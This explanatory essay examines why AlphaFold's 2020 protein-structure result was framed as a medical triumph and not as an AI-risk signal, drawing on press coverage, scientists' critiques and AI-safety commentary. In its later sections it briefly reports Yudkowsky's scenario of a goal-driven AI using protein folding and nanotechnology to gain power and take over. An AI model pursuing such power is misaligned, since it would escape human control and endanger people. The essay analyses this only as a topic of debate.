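# Why AlphaFold Was Received as a Scientific Triumph and Not as a Warning About AI

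## What AlphaFold does and what a risk signal would be

AlphaFold is an artificial intelligence system from Google DeepMind that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Demis Hassabis co-founded the London laboratory as DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. AlphaFold 1 won a structure prediction contest in 2018. AlphaFold 2 won the next round, in 2020, so far ahead of its rivals that the organisers declared a fifty-year-old problem largely solved for single proteins. AlphaFold 3 followed in 2024. The name "AlphaFold" on its own means AlphaFold 2, the version for which Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

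The public saw AlphaFold as good news for medicine. Whether such a large advance should also have worried people depends on what the system does, which takes some biology to explain.

### Proteins and their shapes

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. The chain can have anywhere from a few tens of amino acids to several thousand. A cell strings them together in the order given by its DNA, and the chain then folds into a particular shape. Muscle, antibodies, many hormones and the enzymes that drive the body's chemistry are all proteins, and what each can do depends on its shape. Myoglobin, the example in Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*, stores oxygen in muscle. Its chain folds to leave a small pocket, which holds a molecule containing iron that can pick up oxygen and release it.

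For about sixty years researchers could learn a protein's shape reliably only in the laboratory. The standard method is X-ray crystallography, in which researchers purify the protein, crystallise it, and work out where the atoms sit from the way the crystal scatters X-rays. John Kendrew and Max Perutz produced the first models this way in Cambridge at the end of the 1950s. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that a single structure took months to years, and that the structures of around 100,000 distinct proteins had been determined, compared with billions of known sequences. Even for human proteins, the best-studied case, experiments had covered only 17 per cent of the amino acids, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021).

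Chemists had long suspected that they could calculate a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence. In 1961 the American scientist Christian Anfinsen concluded that the sequence alone determines the shape, because a protein he unfolded returned to the same shape every time it refolded. But a chain of only 100 amino acids could in theory take at least 10⁴⁷ different shapes, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They have revealed proteins’ secrets through computing and artificial intelligence* (2024). Searching them at random would take longer than the age of the universe, yet real proteins fold in milliseconds.

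AlphaFold avoids the search by using evidence from evolution. It looks through databases for similar sequences from other species and lines them up with the given sequence. Amino acids that are far apart along the chain but touch in the folded protein tend to evolve together. If one carries an electric charge, its partner carries the opposite charge, and if a mutation makes one water-repellent, the other tends to become water-repellent too. So if the 12th and 80th amino acids change together across hundreds of species, they probably touch. The idea was old by 2020, but for years it worked badly, because when one amino acid touches a second and the second touches a third, the first and third also seem to change together. Researchers learned to separate direct from indirect pairs well enough to be useful only around 2016, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Computational Protein Design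 and Protein Structure Prediction* (2024) recounts.

DeepMind added a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, and trained it on roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had already solved. The network alternates between the aligned sequences and a map of estimated distances, using each to correct the other. It then places the amino acids in space and runs the draft through the whole process again. It also estimates how reliable each part of the result is. The output is the final folded shape of a protein that the user has specified. How the chain folds into that shape is a separate problem. So is protein design, which starts with a wanted shape and looks for a sequence that would fold into it. David Baker won the other half of the 2024 chemistry prize for protein design.

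### A blind contest and its score

The claim that AlphaFold was a great advance rests mostly on one contest, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), which John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis started in 1994 and which has run every two years since. The organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose structures the laboratories have just solved or are about to solve, and give the competing teams only the sequences. In the 2020 round, CASP14, about 100 teams from more than 20 countries received around 100 sequences, according to CASP's *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020). Teams typically have three weeks to submit their predictions. Independent scientists then compare the predictions with the laboratory results. CASP's rules for its current round bar these assessors from competing in the part they judge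 (CASP, 2026).

The design matters for judging how big the leap was. The answers were not yet public, and some did not yet exist, so they could not have been in the training data, which is a common worry about AI test results. The targets were also difficult. The hardest category, free modelling, consists of proteins with no detectable resemblance to any known structure, and *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* notes that a recently solved protein picked at random would on average be easier to predict than most CASP targets.

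CASP's main score is the global distance test, or GDT, which runs from 0 to 100. Software lays the predicted structure over the real one in the best fit it can find, and counts what percentage of the amino acids land close to their true positions. "Close" has four meanings: within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. (An ångström is a tenth of a nanometre; a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.) The formula in CASP's *Results Table HELP* is a plain average:

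GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

where P₁ is the percentage within 1 ångström, and so on. Suppose that 70 per cent of a protein's amino acids lie within 1 ångström of their true places, 90 per cent within 2, 98 per cent within 4 and all of them within 8. The score is (70 + 90 + 98 + 100) / 4, or 89.5.

The averaging means that a few large errors lower the score only slightly. If a prediction for a protein of 100 amino acids gets 95 exactly right and misplaces a loose tail of five by 20 ångströms each, its GDT is 95. The older measure, the root-mean-square error, is about 4.5 ångströms, which would suggest a mediocre model throughout.

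Mohammed AlQuraishi, who had built structure-prediction models himself, gave a rough guide to the scores in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020). Random guesses score around 20, predictions with the gross arrangement of the chain right score about 50, and those with an accurate arrangement score about 70. Above 90, the small details are right too. CASP's organisers treat 90 as the level at which the remaining differences are no larger than experimental error, so the imaginary protein above falls just short. AlphaFold's median in 2020 was 92.4.

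### What a frame is

A score of 92.4 has no public meaning until someone gives it one, and framing research studies how people do this. *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies* (Graves-Sandriman, 2026), a study of British news about big data and generative AI, uses Robert Entman's 1993 definition, in which a writer frames a subject by selecting some parts of it and making them more prominent than the rest. Entman listed four things a frame may do: define a problem, name its cause, make a moral judgement and recommend a remedy.

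Other scholars have complained that such definitions are too loose to be useful in practice, and they have a point, since every text selects something. Under a stricter test, which Graves-Sandriman takes from Cappella and Jamieson, a frame must have recognisable ideas and wording, appear often in journalism, be distinct from other frames, and exist outside the researcher's imagination.

The frame at issue with AlphaFold, which can be called the beneficial-science frame, presents an AI result as a scientific discovery whose importance lies in medicine and knowledge. The most similar frames in the research are the "social progress" frame that Nisbet and Scheufele found in debates over science policy and the "progress" frame that Weaver, Lively and Bimber found in news about nanotechnology, alongside frames of regulation, conflict and risk.

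DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaFold* (2020), is a nearly pure example of the triumph frame, and Entman's four functions fit it well. The problem is that biologists have been stuck for fifty years on a question that matters for disease. The cause is the astronomical number of shapes a protein could take and the cost of experiments. The judgement is that a community of scientists has achieved something splendid. The remedy is more access to the system. The choice of frame has practical consequences here, because someone who thought first of misuse would want to discuss whether access should be wide at all. The announcement lists scientific limits of the system but no ways of abusing it.

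None of this makes the frame false. AlphaFold was a scientific discovery and has been useful to biologists. An accurate frame can still leave out something readers had reason to know, but it can also leave something out because there was little to report.

### Three things an AI result can signal

A risk signal is an event that gives people reason to raise their estimate of the danger from AI. An AI result can do that by showing that progress is faster than expected, by giving people a harmful tool, or by showing that systems are hard to control. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others.

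AlphaFold plausibly was a signal about the speed of progress. In 2018, AlQuraishi thought that scores above 90 for most proteins would not come until the late 2020s, but they came in 2020. Venki Ramakrishnan, a Nobel laureate in the same area of biology and then president of the Royal Society, said in DeepMind's announcement that the advance had come decades before many in the field would have predicted.

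Such a surprise, though, could mean either that AI was stronger than people thought or that the problem was easier. AlQuraishi acknowledged that structure prediction had turned out to be easier in some ways than his field had assumed. The problem also had unusual advantages: a public archive of solved examples built up over decades, an exact way to score predictions, and an evolutionary record that provided hints. Jumper and colleagues built knowledge of physics and biology into the network's design. Without all of these advantages, deep learning has not had the same success even with RNA, a related molecule. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) found that in the 2024 round of CASP, deep learning still did no better than traditional methods at predicting RNA structures, most likely because far fewer known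 RNA structures are available to learn from.

However, the network relied on attention, which language models also use. Its training took the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics processors for a few weeks, which DeepMind called modest by the standards of the day, so nobody watching for enormous computing budgets would have anticipated the result. The safest inference for AI in general is probably a limited one. Even if proteins are a special case, experts in a field that carefully measured its progress with blind tests every two years were wrong by most of a decade about when a machine would reach laboratory accuracy.

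Misuse is the danger that people will use a system to do harm, whatever the system itself is like. Specialists disagree about how much AlphaFold increases this danger. The program predicts the shape of a protein the user already has in mind and does not propose new ones, unlike biological design tools, which generate proteins or other biomolecules on request. The distinction is not clean, however. After the 2020 contest, Baker saw the potential of this kind of network and added one to Rosetta, his own design software, and the Academy credits the change with helping the design of new proteins. AlphaFold can also predict the structures of dangerous proteins. DeepMind's announcement presented predictions for several proteins of the virus that causes COVID-19 as a sign that the method could help in a future pandemic. A biosecurity specialist might worry about the same ability, while recognizing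 that a predicted structure is far from a working weapon.

The worry about control, that a system will act in ways its makers did not intend and cannot easily correct, hardly applies to AlphaFold. It takes a protein sequence and produces a set of coordinates. It cannot converse, make plans or act on anything outside that task, and when it is wrong, the result is an incorrect protein structure, often with a low confidence estimate attached. The argument that a laboratory able to build AlphaFold could also build systems that are harder to control is about the pace of progress. Journalists who covered AlphaFold in 2020 without mentioning loss of control left out nothing important about AlphaFold itself.

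### The claim in four premises

Given these definitions, the claim that AlphaFold was a warning that looked like a triumph can be split into four premises, each of which could be false even if the others are true.

1. AlphaFold was a capability leap, meaning a gain much larger than the preceding trend had led experts to expect.
2. The people who told its story told it as beneficial science.
3. It stayed out of public discussion of AI risk. This is a claim about an absence, so it depends on where one looks: a newspaper, a forum for AI researchers and a meeting on biosecurity might each give a different answer.
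4. The framing and the narrow domain explain why. This premise is causal, and its two halves pull against each other. Graves-Sandriman cites studies in which the opinions of readers and viewers often mirrored the way the news had framed a technology, which gives some support to the idea that a cheerful story produced a cheerful public. But if AlphaFold's narrowness meant that there was little danger to report, then people stayed quiet because they had judged the matter correctly, and they might have done so under any frame.

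## The 2020 competition result and its press coverage

CASP's organisers announced the result on 30 November 2020, at the start of a conference held online because of the pandemic. AlphaFold's median score was 92.4. About two thirds of its predictions scored above 90, the level of laboratory accuracy, and most of the others were close to that level.

### How large the gain was

For most of CASP's history, programs predicted the hard proteins poorly. In 1994 they scored about 20 on them, roughly the same as random guessing. From 2006 to 2016 the best score at each contest was still only 30 or 40, according to the science writer Tom Chivers in UnHerd's *DeepMind’s superhuman intelligence* (2020). AlphaFold 1 scored a little under 60 in 2018.

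For the hardest proteins, the scores were about 40 in 2016, nearly 60 in 2018 and 87.0, AlphaFold's median, in 2020. Many accounts, including *AlphaFold 2* in the machine-learning newsletter Dynamically Typed, use 92.4 as the 2020 figure in this series. That overstates the jump a little, because 92.4 is for all the proteins.

A straight line through the first two of those scores gives nearly 80 for 2020, not far short of 87, so anyone who believed that the 2018 gain would repeat could have foreseen part of the leap two years early. Mohammed AlQuraishi did not believe it would. After the 2018 contest he forecast that the median over all targets would reach between 70 and 90 by 2022. When he heard in 2020 that DeepMind was about to claim a solution, he guessed that it had scored about 80. He also expected that scores above 90 would have to wait until the late 2020s, but this is weaker evidence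 because he admits in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that he never wrote it down at the time.

He also points out that the second-best group in 2020 was about as accurate as he had expected the field to be in 2022, so his forecast would have looked good without DeepMind in the contest. Even that comparison overstates the rest of the field's independent progress, because its strongest groups had by then adopted ideas from AlphaFold 1, according to the Oxford Protein Informatics Group's *CASP14*, written by a doctoral student who attended the conference.

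AlphaFold's lead over its rivals was much larger than any in recent contests, where the top groups usually finished close together. On the hardest proteins it finished 25 points ahead of the next best group. On moderately difficult ones it scored around 90, while the best of the others typically scored 75. It made the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets, whereas AlphaFold 1 had done so for a third of its targets.

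The organisers checked whether AlphaFold had done well because they had chosen easy proteins, and found that, judged by resemblance to known structures, the 2020 targets were harder than those of earlier contests. Some of them also worried that DeepMind had cheated. Andrei Lupas, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Developmental Biology and one of the assessors, therefore chose as a target a membrane protein whose structure his own laboratory had failed to work out in ten years, so there was no solved structure to copy. With AlphaFold's model as a guide, his group solved the structure in half an hour. Osnat Herzberg's group compared the prediction with its own finished structure, noticed a disagreement over one amino acid, rechecked the data and found that the mistake was in the experiment.

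AlphaFold also had failures, with five of its predictions scoring below 70. In two cases, the laboratory structure came from nuclear magnetic resonance, a technique often used on floppy proteins that have no single shape. In three, the protein belonged to a larger complex, which AlphaFold could not yet take into account.

On this evidence, AlphaFold was a capability leap in the sense defined earlier. A well-informed specialist had already raised his forecasts because of AlphaFold 1, and they were still off by years.

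### From press release to headline

Journalists had the story before the public did. Hassabis spoke at a briefing held by the Science Media Centre, a British press office that puts reporters in touch with scientists, and CASP embargoed its press release until 3:30 p.m. London time. About an hour earlier, Tom Whipple, the science editor of The Times, told his Twitter followers to expect something big. Fortune's AI editor had a long feature ready. *Know when to fold ’em* (Kahn, 2020) begins on a cold night in Seoul in 2016, when Hassabis, whose Go program had just beaten the champion Lee Sedol, tells a colleague that protein folding will be next. A feature like this depends on interviews that the company grants in advance.

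Reporters worked mainly from two documents, DeepMind's blog post and a more medically focused release from CASP. DeepMind's title called AlphaFold a solution to a grand challenge in biology. The CASP organisers' title was about medical research, and their first paragraph named cancer, dementia and COVID-19. So university scientists with no commercial stake in DeepMind, as well as Google's publicity department, chose to present AlphaFold as beneficial science, which was an obvious choice in the first winter of the pandemic.

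Seven people supplied quotations for the two documents, and all of them had made their careers in protein science or drug development. Some had ties to the contest or to DeepMind. John Moult chaired the contest, and Lupas was an assessor who had just used AlphaFold to rescue his own project. Arthur Levinson, a former head of the biotechnology company Genentech, ran Calico, which had the same parent company as DeepMind. CASP introduced Janet Thornton, a senior British structural biologist, as unaffiliated with either the contest or DeepMind, though Nature's reporter noted that she had once been an assessor. These ties don't make their praise insincere. But reporters who contacted the people quoted would find experts on what the result meant for biology and nobody outside DeepMind who could explain what it meant for AI.

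The claims grew between the press release and the headlines, starting within the release itself. In its text, Andriy Kryshtafovych, one of the organisers, said that quick and accurate structures could revolutionise the life sciences. The release's title applied the claim to medical research, and BBC Science Focus applied it to the way we treat disease. The Daily Mail's headline was "Riddle that could cure the incurable".

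The BBC's headline was "One of biology's biggest mysteries 'largely solved' by AI". Both phrases match the CASP release, in which Thornton called protein folding one of biology's biggest mysteries and Kryshtafovych said the problem was largely solved for single proteins, a qualification the headline left out. A Nature feature, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation as *Artificial intelligence powers protein-folding predictions* (2021), later picked out this headline and one other as sensational.

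Nature's reporter, Ewen Callaway, wrote the most careful of the early news stories, which Scientific American also ran as *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*. He explained the contest, gave the rival teams' scores, and said that AlphaFold struggled with complexes and matched structures from magnetic resonance poorly. Nature's original headline, *‘It will change everything’*, was a remark by Lupas. Callaway mentioned DeepMind's long-term aim of building programs with broad, human-like intelligence only in his closing paragraph, as background to Hassabis's remark that this was the company's most significant work so far in real-world impact.

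Cade Metz, who covers AI, wrote the New York Times story (2020), so the lack of an AI angle cannot be explained by newspapers assigning the subject to health reporters. Google News lists the headline as "London A.I. Lab Claims Breakthrough That Could Accelerate Drug Discovery". Metz reported that the method would speed up only a small part of drug discovery, that it came too late to matter much for the coronavirus, and that clinical trials would still take time. Lupas, whom he interviewed, hoped that AlphaFold could help doctors face the next pandemic with existing drugs.

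Several writers contrasted the result with DeepMind's earlier successes at games. Kahn wrote that the Go victory had little concrete impact outside Go and computer science, while protein folding could transform much of human life. The New Statesman (2020) drew the same contrast and mentioned in passing that the Go program had arrived a decade earlier than expected. A reader could have noticed that the same laboratory had beaten expert forecasts by years, twice in less than five years, in two quite different fields. But these writers made the comparison to show that the new result was useful and the old one had not been.

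The best record of the British headlines is *Protein folding and science communication*, a post on the blog Making Science Public by Brigitte Nerlich, who studies the language people use about science. She found "holy grail" in The Times on two successive days, in the Daily Star and in the i. In another Times headline, DeepMind's computer solved the puzzle of life itself. The headlines turned what DeepMind had called a problem into a mystery, a riddle or a puzzle, and often changed "solve" to "crack". Nerlich found most of the articles fairly sober and suspected that sub-editors were responsible for the language in the headlines.

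Nerlich described her reading as a quick look, so it is informal evidence from one attentive scholar. She did not count stories or say how she chose them. She was also looking for hype and worn-out metaphors rather than warnings, so there may have been alarmed headlines that she did not mention. Her examples still give some evidence that the triumph frame was present in the coverage and was not just a label an analyst applied afterwards. Three newspapers with very different readers used the same metaphor for the same event within two days, which partly meets the stricter test that a frame's wording be recognisable and appear often in journalism.

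The most widely repeated sentence from the launch was Venki Ramakrishnan's, about the advance coming decades early. BBC Science Focus printed it, and DeepMind put it at the top of the description of its podcast episode *A breakthrough unfolds*, next to Nature's headline. The description misdated the breakthrough to December 2019. Metz reported without attribution that many scientists had thought such an advance was years or decades away.

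Taken literally, Ramakrishnan's sentence is about the speed of progress, and it is probably somewhat too strong, since AlQuraishi's own error was more like eight years. But it came between "stunning advance" and a wish to see how biology would change, so "decades early" reads as a measure of how good the news was. Others responded with personal happiness. Moult told Metz that he had always hoped to live to see this day, and Thornton told Callaway that she had begun to think she would not. Readers would have heard a warning in these remarks only if they had asked which other forecasts about AI might be wrong by as much, and none of the people quoted had reason to raise that question.

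### The dispute over "solved"

Within days, scientists were arguing in public about the result, and their argument was over the word "solved".

Stephen Curry, a structural biologist at Imperial College London, objected on 2 December in *No, DeepMind has not solved protein folding* (Occam's Typewriter, 2020). He called AlphaFold a big step forward, but noted that a third of its predictions had fallen short of laboratory accuracy and that nobody could tell which third until the experimental answers came in. He asked whether anyone would buy a satnav that was right 67 per cent of the time. Ten days later he crossed out the satnav comparison, having decided that his argument missed a more important point about how the scores worked, and referred readers to AlQuraishi, who he said knew the field much better. Curry's objection was also weaker than it looked because AlphaFold estimated the reliability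 of its own predictions. AlQuraishi thought these estimates good enough to have alerted DeepMind's team to a poor prediction for a coronavirus protein, although he wanted more evidence.

Curry's point about precision held up better. DeepMind had given AlphaFold's average error as about 1.6 ångströms, and Curry could not tell whether that covered every atom or only the backbone of the chain, which is easier to get right. AlQuraishi's breakdown shows that it covered only the backbone. Half the predictions were within 1.6 ångströms for the backbone, and within 2.1 for all atoms. Drug designers, Curry wrote, need to know atomic positions to within about 0.3 ångströms, and even AlphaFold's best prediction was off by 0.9 over all atoms. AlQuraishi agreed that the system would not change drug discovery in the short term. He added that finding a drug's target is an early and relatively cheap stage,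 and that most of the cost comes later. If they were right, the headlines about cures made the least well supported claim in the coverage.

The Oxford student recalculated the errors from CASP's public data and got a mean of 3.8 ångströms, more than twice DeepMind's figure of 1.6. Only 36 per cent of the predictions were within 2 ångströms, and 86 per cent were within 5. Most of the difference probably comes from the kind of average used. DeepMind's figure agrees with AlQuraishi's median for the backbone, and a few very bad predictions can raise a mean well above the median. If nine predictions are each off by 1.5 ångströms and a tenth is off by 25, the median is 1.5 and the mean is 3.85. Both averages are correct, but a biologist relying on a single prediction should know that it could be one of the very bad ones.

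The student who had produced the less flattering figures still sided with the organisers. In the student's view, AlphaFold had solved structure prediction in general, though not for every kind of protein, but it had not solved folding itself. Sheena Radford of the University of Leeds made the same distinction in the Royal Society of Biology's *Will AlphaFold change bioscience research?*, where she called the route a protein takes through billions of possible shapes the real protein folding problem.

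The science writer Philip Ball went further in Chemistry World's *Predicting protein structure doesn't necessarily say much about function*. The researchers who took up Christian Anfinsen's idea had hoped to find the rules that lead from sequence to shape. AlphaFold finds correlations in known structures but doesn't provide those rules, so in Ball's view it bypasses the folding problem instead of solving it. A structure also doesn't reveal what a protein does. Proteins with very similar shapes can behave quite differently, many change shape as they work, and some have long stretches with no fixed shape.

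In a tweet that Nerlich reproduced, the computational biologist Lior Pachter wrote that he did not mind Google's hype but did mind biologists "who ought to know better" shouting that protein folding was solved. Max Little, a computer scientist at the University of Birmingham, was sceptical about what AlphaFold could do in practice, according to ZME Science (2020), which took his comments from Business Insider. He was one of a handful of researchers who suspected that success on CASP's targets might not carry over to the greater variety of real problems.

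AlQuraishi responded by specifying what he meant by a solution. He listed five different problems that people call protein folding and claimed a solution for one of them, predicting the structure of a single protein chain from a list of related sequences. He called a problem scientific if nobody knows whether a route to the answer exists, and engineering if competent people know what the solution requires, even if it may take more work. In his view, AlphaFold had made predicting the structure of single chains, and probably of complexes too, an engineering problem, while the folding process itself remained a scientific one.

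Once the terms were clear, the two sides disagreed about little. Curry, Ball and the Oxford student all accepted that AlphaFold was far ahead of everything else and that its predictions would be useful, and AlQuraishi accepted most of their exceptions. He noticed that researchers whose own work AlphaFold had made partly obsolete were the most willing to call the problem solved, and that opinion was more mixed in more distant fields.

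### Whether anyone asked about danger

The critics asked whether the claim was too large. In their four pieces, Curry, Ball, AlQuraishi and the Oxford student did not discuss whether someone could misuse the system or what such fast progress might mean for AI in general. Neither did Callaway or Metz in their stories.

Some of the critics used language common in arguments about AI risk, but they were worried about other things. Ball called the system's reasoning a black box, a standard complaint among people who fear that nobody will be able to check what advanced AI is doing, but his concern was that a black box gives chemists no explanation. When he warned on Twitter that an idea was "badly and sometimes even dangerously untrue", he meant the idea that the secret of life is a code waiting to be cracked. The Oxford student wrote that the result raised questions about the ethics of artificial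 intelligence, meaning whether Alphabet should profit from decades of taxpayer-funded research.

The gap in computing power also troubled the student. The two leading academic groups said they had trained their models on about four graphics processors for a couple of weeks, while DeepMind had used 100 to 200. The student guessed that the whole project, including failed experiments, had cost several million dollars in computing. DeepMind called its computing modest, but it was beyond even the best-funded academic groups in the field. AlQuraishi described the company as a "terrifying bulldozer" because he saw it as a threat to academic careers.

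The critics wanted DeepMind to be more open. AlQuraishi complained that its conference talk gave almost no detail and that withholding the method would poison the community's goodwill. More than a third of the written questions at that session were about whether DeepMind would release its code. These were reasonable demands from scientists who wanted to check and build on the work. Anyone concerned about misuse would at least have asked whether part of the system should be withheld, and would have found no support on either side of the argument over the word "solved".

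Chivers's article, published on 1 December on the British opinion site UnHerd, is an exception. Most of it is an enthusiastic explanation of protein folding, but Chivers had noticed Hassabis mention at the press briefing that DeepMind's ultimate aim was general AI, a system able to do any intellectual task that a person can. Chivers told his readers that many people worry about such a system destroying the world. He recalled a DeepMind employee who had conceded that this could happen and said that the company would make sure it did not. He also doubted whether "narrow" still described DeepMind's technology, now that what looked to him like much the same system could master chess, Go, video games and proteins.

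That last argument does not hold up. Chivers warned that his understanding was inexpert, and both Kahn and Metz described a different history. DeepMind had first wanted to reuse the method behind its Go program, which improved by playing against itself, but protein folding has no opponent. The team switched to learning from known structures, and after 2018 it designed a new kind of network specifically for proteins. Neither AlphaFold nor the Go program could do the other's task. Chivers had a stronger case about the laboratory, which did have a general ability to take on one hard problem after another. He thought anyone who bet against DeepMind reaching its larger goal would be brave.

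His article was not a warning, and he called himself obsessed with the company. Still, some readers who commented on it wrote about danger. One compared the technology to nuclear power, as something useful when applied as intended and an extinction event when misapplied. Another despaired at the employee's optimism. Others replied that the technology was only pattern-matching and no nearer to real intelligence than the programs of the 1960s. A comment thread on an opinion site is weak evidence of public opinion, and UnHerd's readers may have been unusually pessimistic. But these commenters, who had read about AlphaFold as a step towards general AI, did argue about whether AI was safe.

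## First reactions among AI specialists and people worried about AI

By 2020 some researchers and bloggers had been warning for more than a decade that advanced AI could kill everyone. Many of them wrote on LessWrong, a forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best known of them, had started in 2009. They already knew that an AI result might be bad news, so their reaction helps test the idea that cheerful newspaper coverage kept people calm.

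### What Yudkowsky had written before the contest

In a 2008 chapter on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky described an advanced AI that solves protein folding as a step toward gaining power. Anyone who remembered the chapter could have read the AlphaFold news of 30 November 2020 as that step coming true.

AlphaFold resembles the AI in the chapter less than it seems to, because that AI has aims and acts on them, and AlphaFold has none. DeepMind had shown that a program could solve protein folding without being generally intelligent, which is partly reassuring because the achievement did not mean that a powerful mind had arrived. But a later system with aims could run AlphaFold instead of solving the problem itself.

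Yudkowsky had also argued that no single event would signal to everyone that it was time to worry about AI. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) opens with a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke slowly filled the room. Students who were alone responded 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky thinks people in a group hold back because they fear looking foolish. He argues that smoke is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, but people leave when the alarm rings because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

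He expected AI to produce many warning signs but no clear alarm. After each impressive result, people could say either that AI had become more capable or that the task was easier than anyone had thought. The second explanation would often be right, because the first impressive tasks that machines manage tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. He wrote that when the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, the world mostly learned that a machine can play chess without general techniques. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, impressed him more because its methods looked fairly general. But he admitted that he did not know whether it meant general AI was near, and that anyone could reply that Go had been easy.

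AlphaFold fits this description closely, since even AlQuraishi, who was surprised by it, thought an easier problem was part of the explanation. Yudkowsky also gave examples of experts who, like AlQuraishi, had expected a breakthrough to take longer than it did. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Yudkowsky argued that the people with the best ideas determine when a breakthrough happens, while most forecasters know only what the average expert knows. In protein structure prediction, the people with the best ideas worked at DeepMind, and the forecasters mostly worked in universities.

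The essay also describes a conference where most of the AI leaders on a panel agreed that general AI was far off. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. Yudkowsky added that Hassabis was present, so the panel knew that if they named something that wasn't impossible enough, he would have DeepMind do it.

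According to Yudkowsky, leading scientists had said they would be convinced that general AI was near if they could see how to build it with their current tools, if their own work no longer felt difficult, or if an AI struck them as very smart, for example in conversation. AlphaFold, which turns protein sequences into coordinates, was never going to meet any of these conditions.

The essay is hard to apply to AlphaFold because it leads readers to expect the same calm whether or not there is danger. People may have kept quiet because they did not want to look foolish, or because a protein program gave them nothing to fear, and the two would look the same from outside. One commenter thought that some events would change public attitudes immediately. The commenter's examples were home robots whose speech unsettles people and an AI virus that attacks a nuclear power station, and AlphaFold was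 nothing like either.

### A thread on LessWrong

On the day of DeepMind's announcement, adamShimi (2020), in *[Linkpost] AlphaFold*, posted a link to it on LessWrong. The user thought that this was a useful application of AI that did not really make AI more capable, and that it was therefore "net positive, even judged by a safety mindset", and asked whether others thought differently.

Twenty-two comments followed. Five of them, including two by adamShimi, were about danger. DirectedEvolution doubted that many technical advances are purely good for humanity's chances of survival, because better bioengineering might make biological weapons easier to create and any advance in AI increases the demand for AI. James_Miller wrote that AlphaFold might greatly increase funding for AI and draw talented people into it, which would bring forward the arrival of an AI far more intelligent than people.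 According to dxu, the direct effect on the risk of extinction was small, but the result was another reason to expect powerful AI sooner, as AlphaGo had been.

In reply, adamShimi said that the post was about the risk from AI itself, which AlphaFold did not directly increase the way GPT-3 did. OpenAI had presented GPT-3, a language model (a program trained to continue any text), about six months earlier. The effect on funding and recruitment was probably a real problem, adamShimi agreed, but it applied to every advance in AI, and if advances were going to happen anyway, it was better to have more like AlphaFold.

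The commenters were partly answering two different questions, whether AlphaFold does more good than harm and whether it should make people expect powerful AI sooner. Because a harmless event can be good evidence of a danger, adamShimi and dxu could both be right. The risk signal defined earlier, which is based on the speed of progress, concerns the second question. Only dxu's short comment treated the result as this kind of signal, and nobody replied to it.

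Most of the thread was about biology. In the highest-rated comment, a user wondered how AlphaFold would do on proteins without known relatives, and whether it could run in reverse and design new ones. Nobody connected designing proteins with DirectedEvolution's remark about weapons. Some commenters used terms from AI risk with other meanings, as critics in the press had. One foresaw a "race dynamic" in which drug companies would hurry to patent molecules. Another said that gene editing was now closer to true nanotechnology, which Yudkowsky describes as one of the things an AI might use to take over the world. This commenter was interested in how the result would affect the value of gene-editing companies.

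The longest disagreement was over whether protein structures are useful. The user johnswentworth predicted that AlphaFold would make little difference to biology or medicine. He thought that what matters about a protein is which reactions it takes part in and how fast they go, and that measuring this directly is much cheaper than calculating it from the structure. Others objected that chemists use structures to find molecules that bind to a protein, and one said his prediction was hard to believe when Nature had reported the opposite.

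Within a day of the result, someone in a thread on a forum devoted partly to AI risk asked whether AlphaFold was dangerous, and the leading answer was that it was not very dangerous. The post linked to DeepMind's triumphant account, so these readers had seen it. Some questioned it, but most then went back to discussing proteins. The thread had only 22 comments, so it cannot represent the whole community.

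### Jack Clark's newsletter

Jack Clark worked on policy at OpenAI in 2020 and later co-founded Anthropic. His newsletter, *Import AI*, went out to people who followed AI research and its political consequences. The first item in *Import AI 226*, published on 7 December 2020, was about AlphaFold.

Clark repeated Andrei Lupas's remark that the result would change everything, and called the system a first version that would need to model moving proteins and finer detail. He closed most items with a paragraph on why the news mattered, and in this one he drew a conclusion about AI in general. He wrote that with enough computing power and a clever design, people could use a learning system to predict "eerily accurate things" about the machinery of life, and might one day explore many of their most fundamental questions by applying computing power to such systems. Few people who wrote about AlphaFold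 that winter made such a large claim about AI. He did not mention any danger, from misuse or from faster progress.

Clark made this omission even though he wrote about the harms and risks of AI elsewhere in the same issue. He covered a new database of AI accidents, whose entries included a fatal crash involving a self-driving car and a wrongful arrest caused by face recognition. He also described a large Chinese language model and found it somewhat surprising that its makers had not studied its biases. The issue ended with his short story about a robot that goes on playing the piano in a city where war has killed everyone.

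Clark also reported that Timnit Gebru had left Google, where she had co-led an AI ethics team. After an internal review, Google had asked her to retract a paper she co-wrote about the risks of very large language models. She said the company dismissed her after she sent an internal email criticising the review. More than 1,500 Google employees and 2,000 other people had signed an open letter supporting her. Clark had read a draft of the paper and thought such work useful because Google had already built one of these models into its search engine and OpenAI was releasing GPT-3. He could not understand why Google had tried to suppress the paper and, by doing so, made it one of the most widely read of the year. Matthew van der Merwe, who wrote the newsletter's policy section, thought the field needs researchers who are free to criticise the leading companies but also needs them to take part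 in the most advanced work, which increasingly happens inside those companies.

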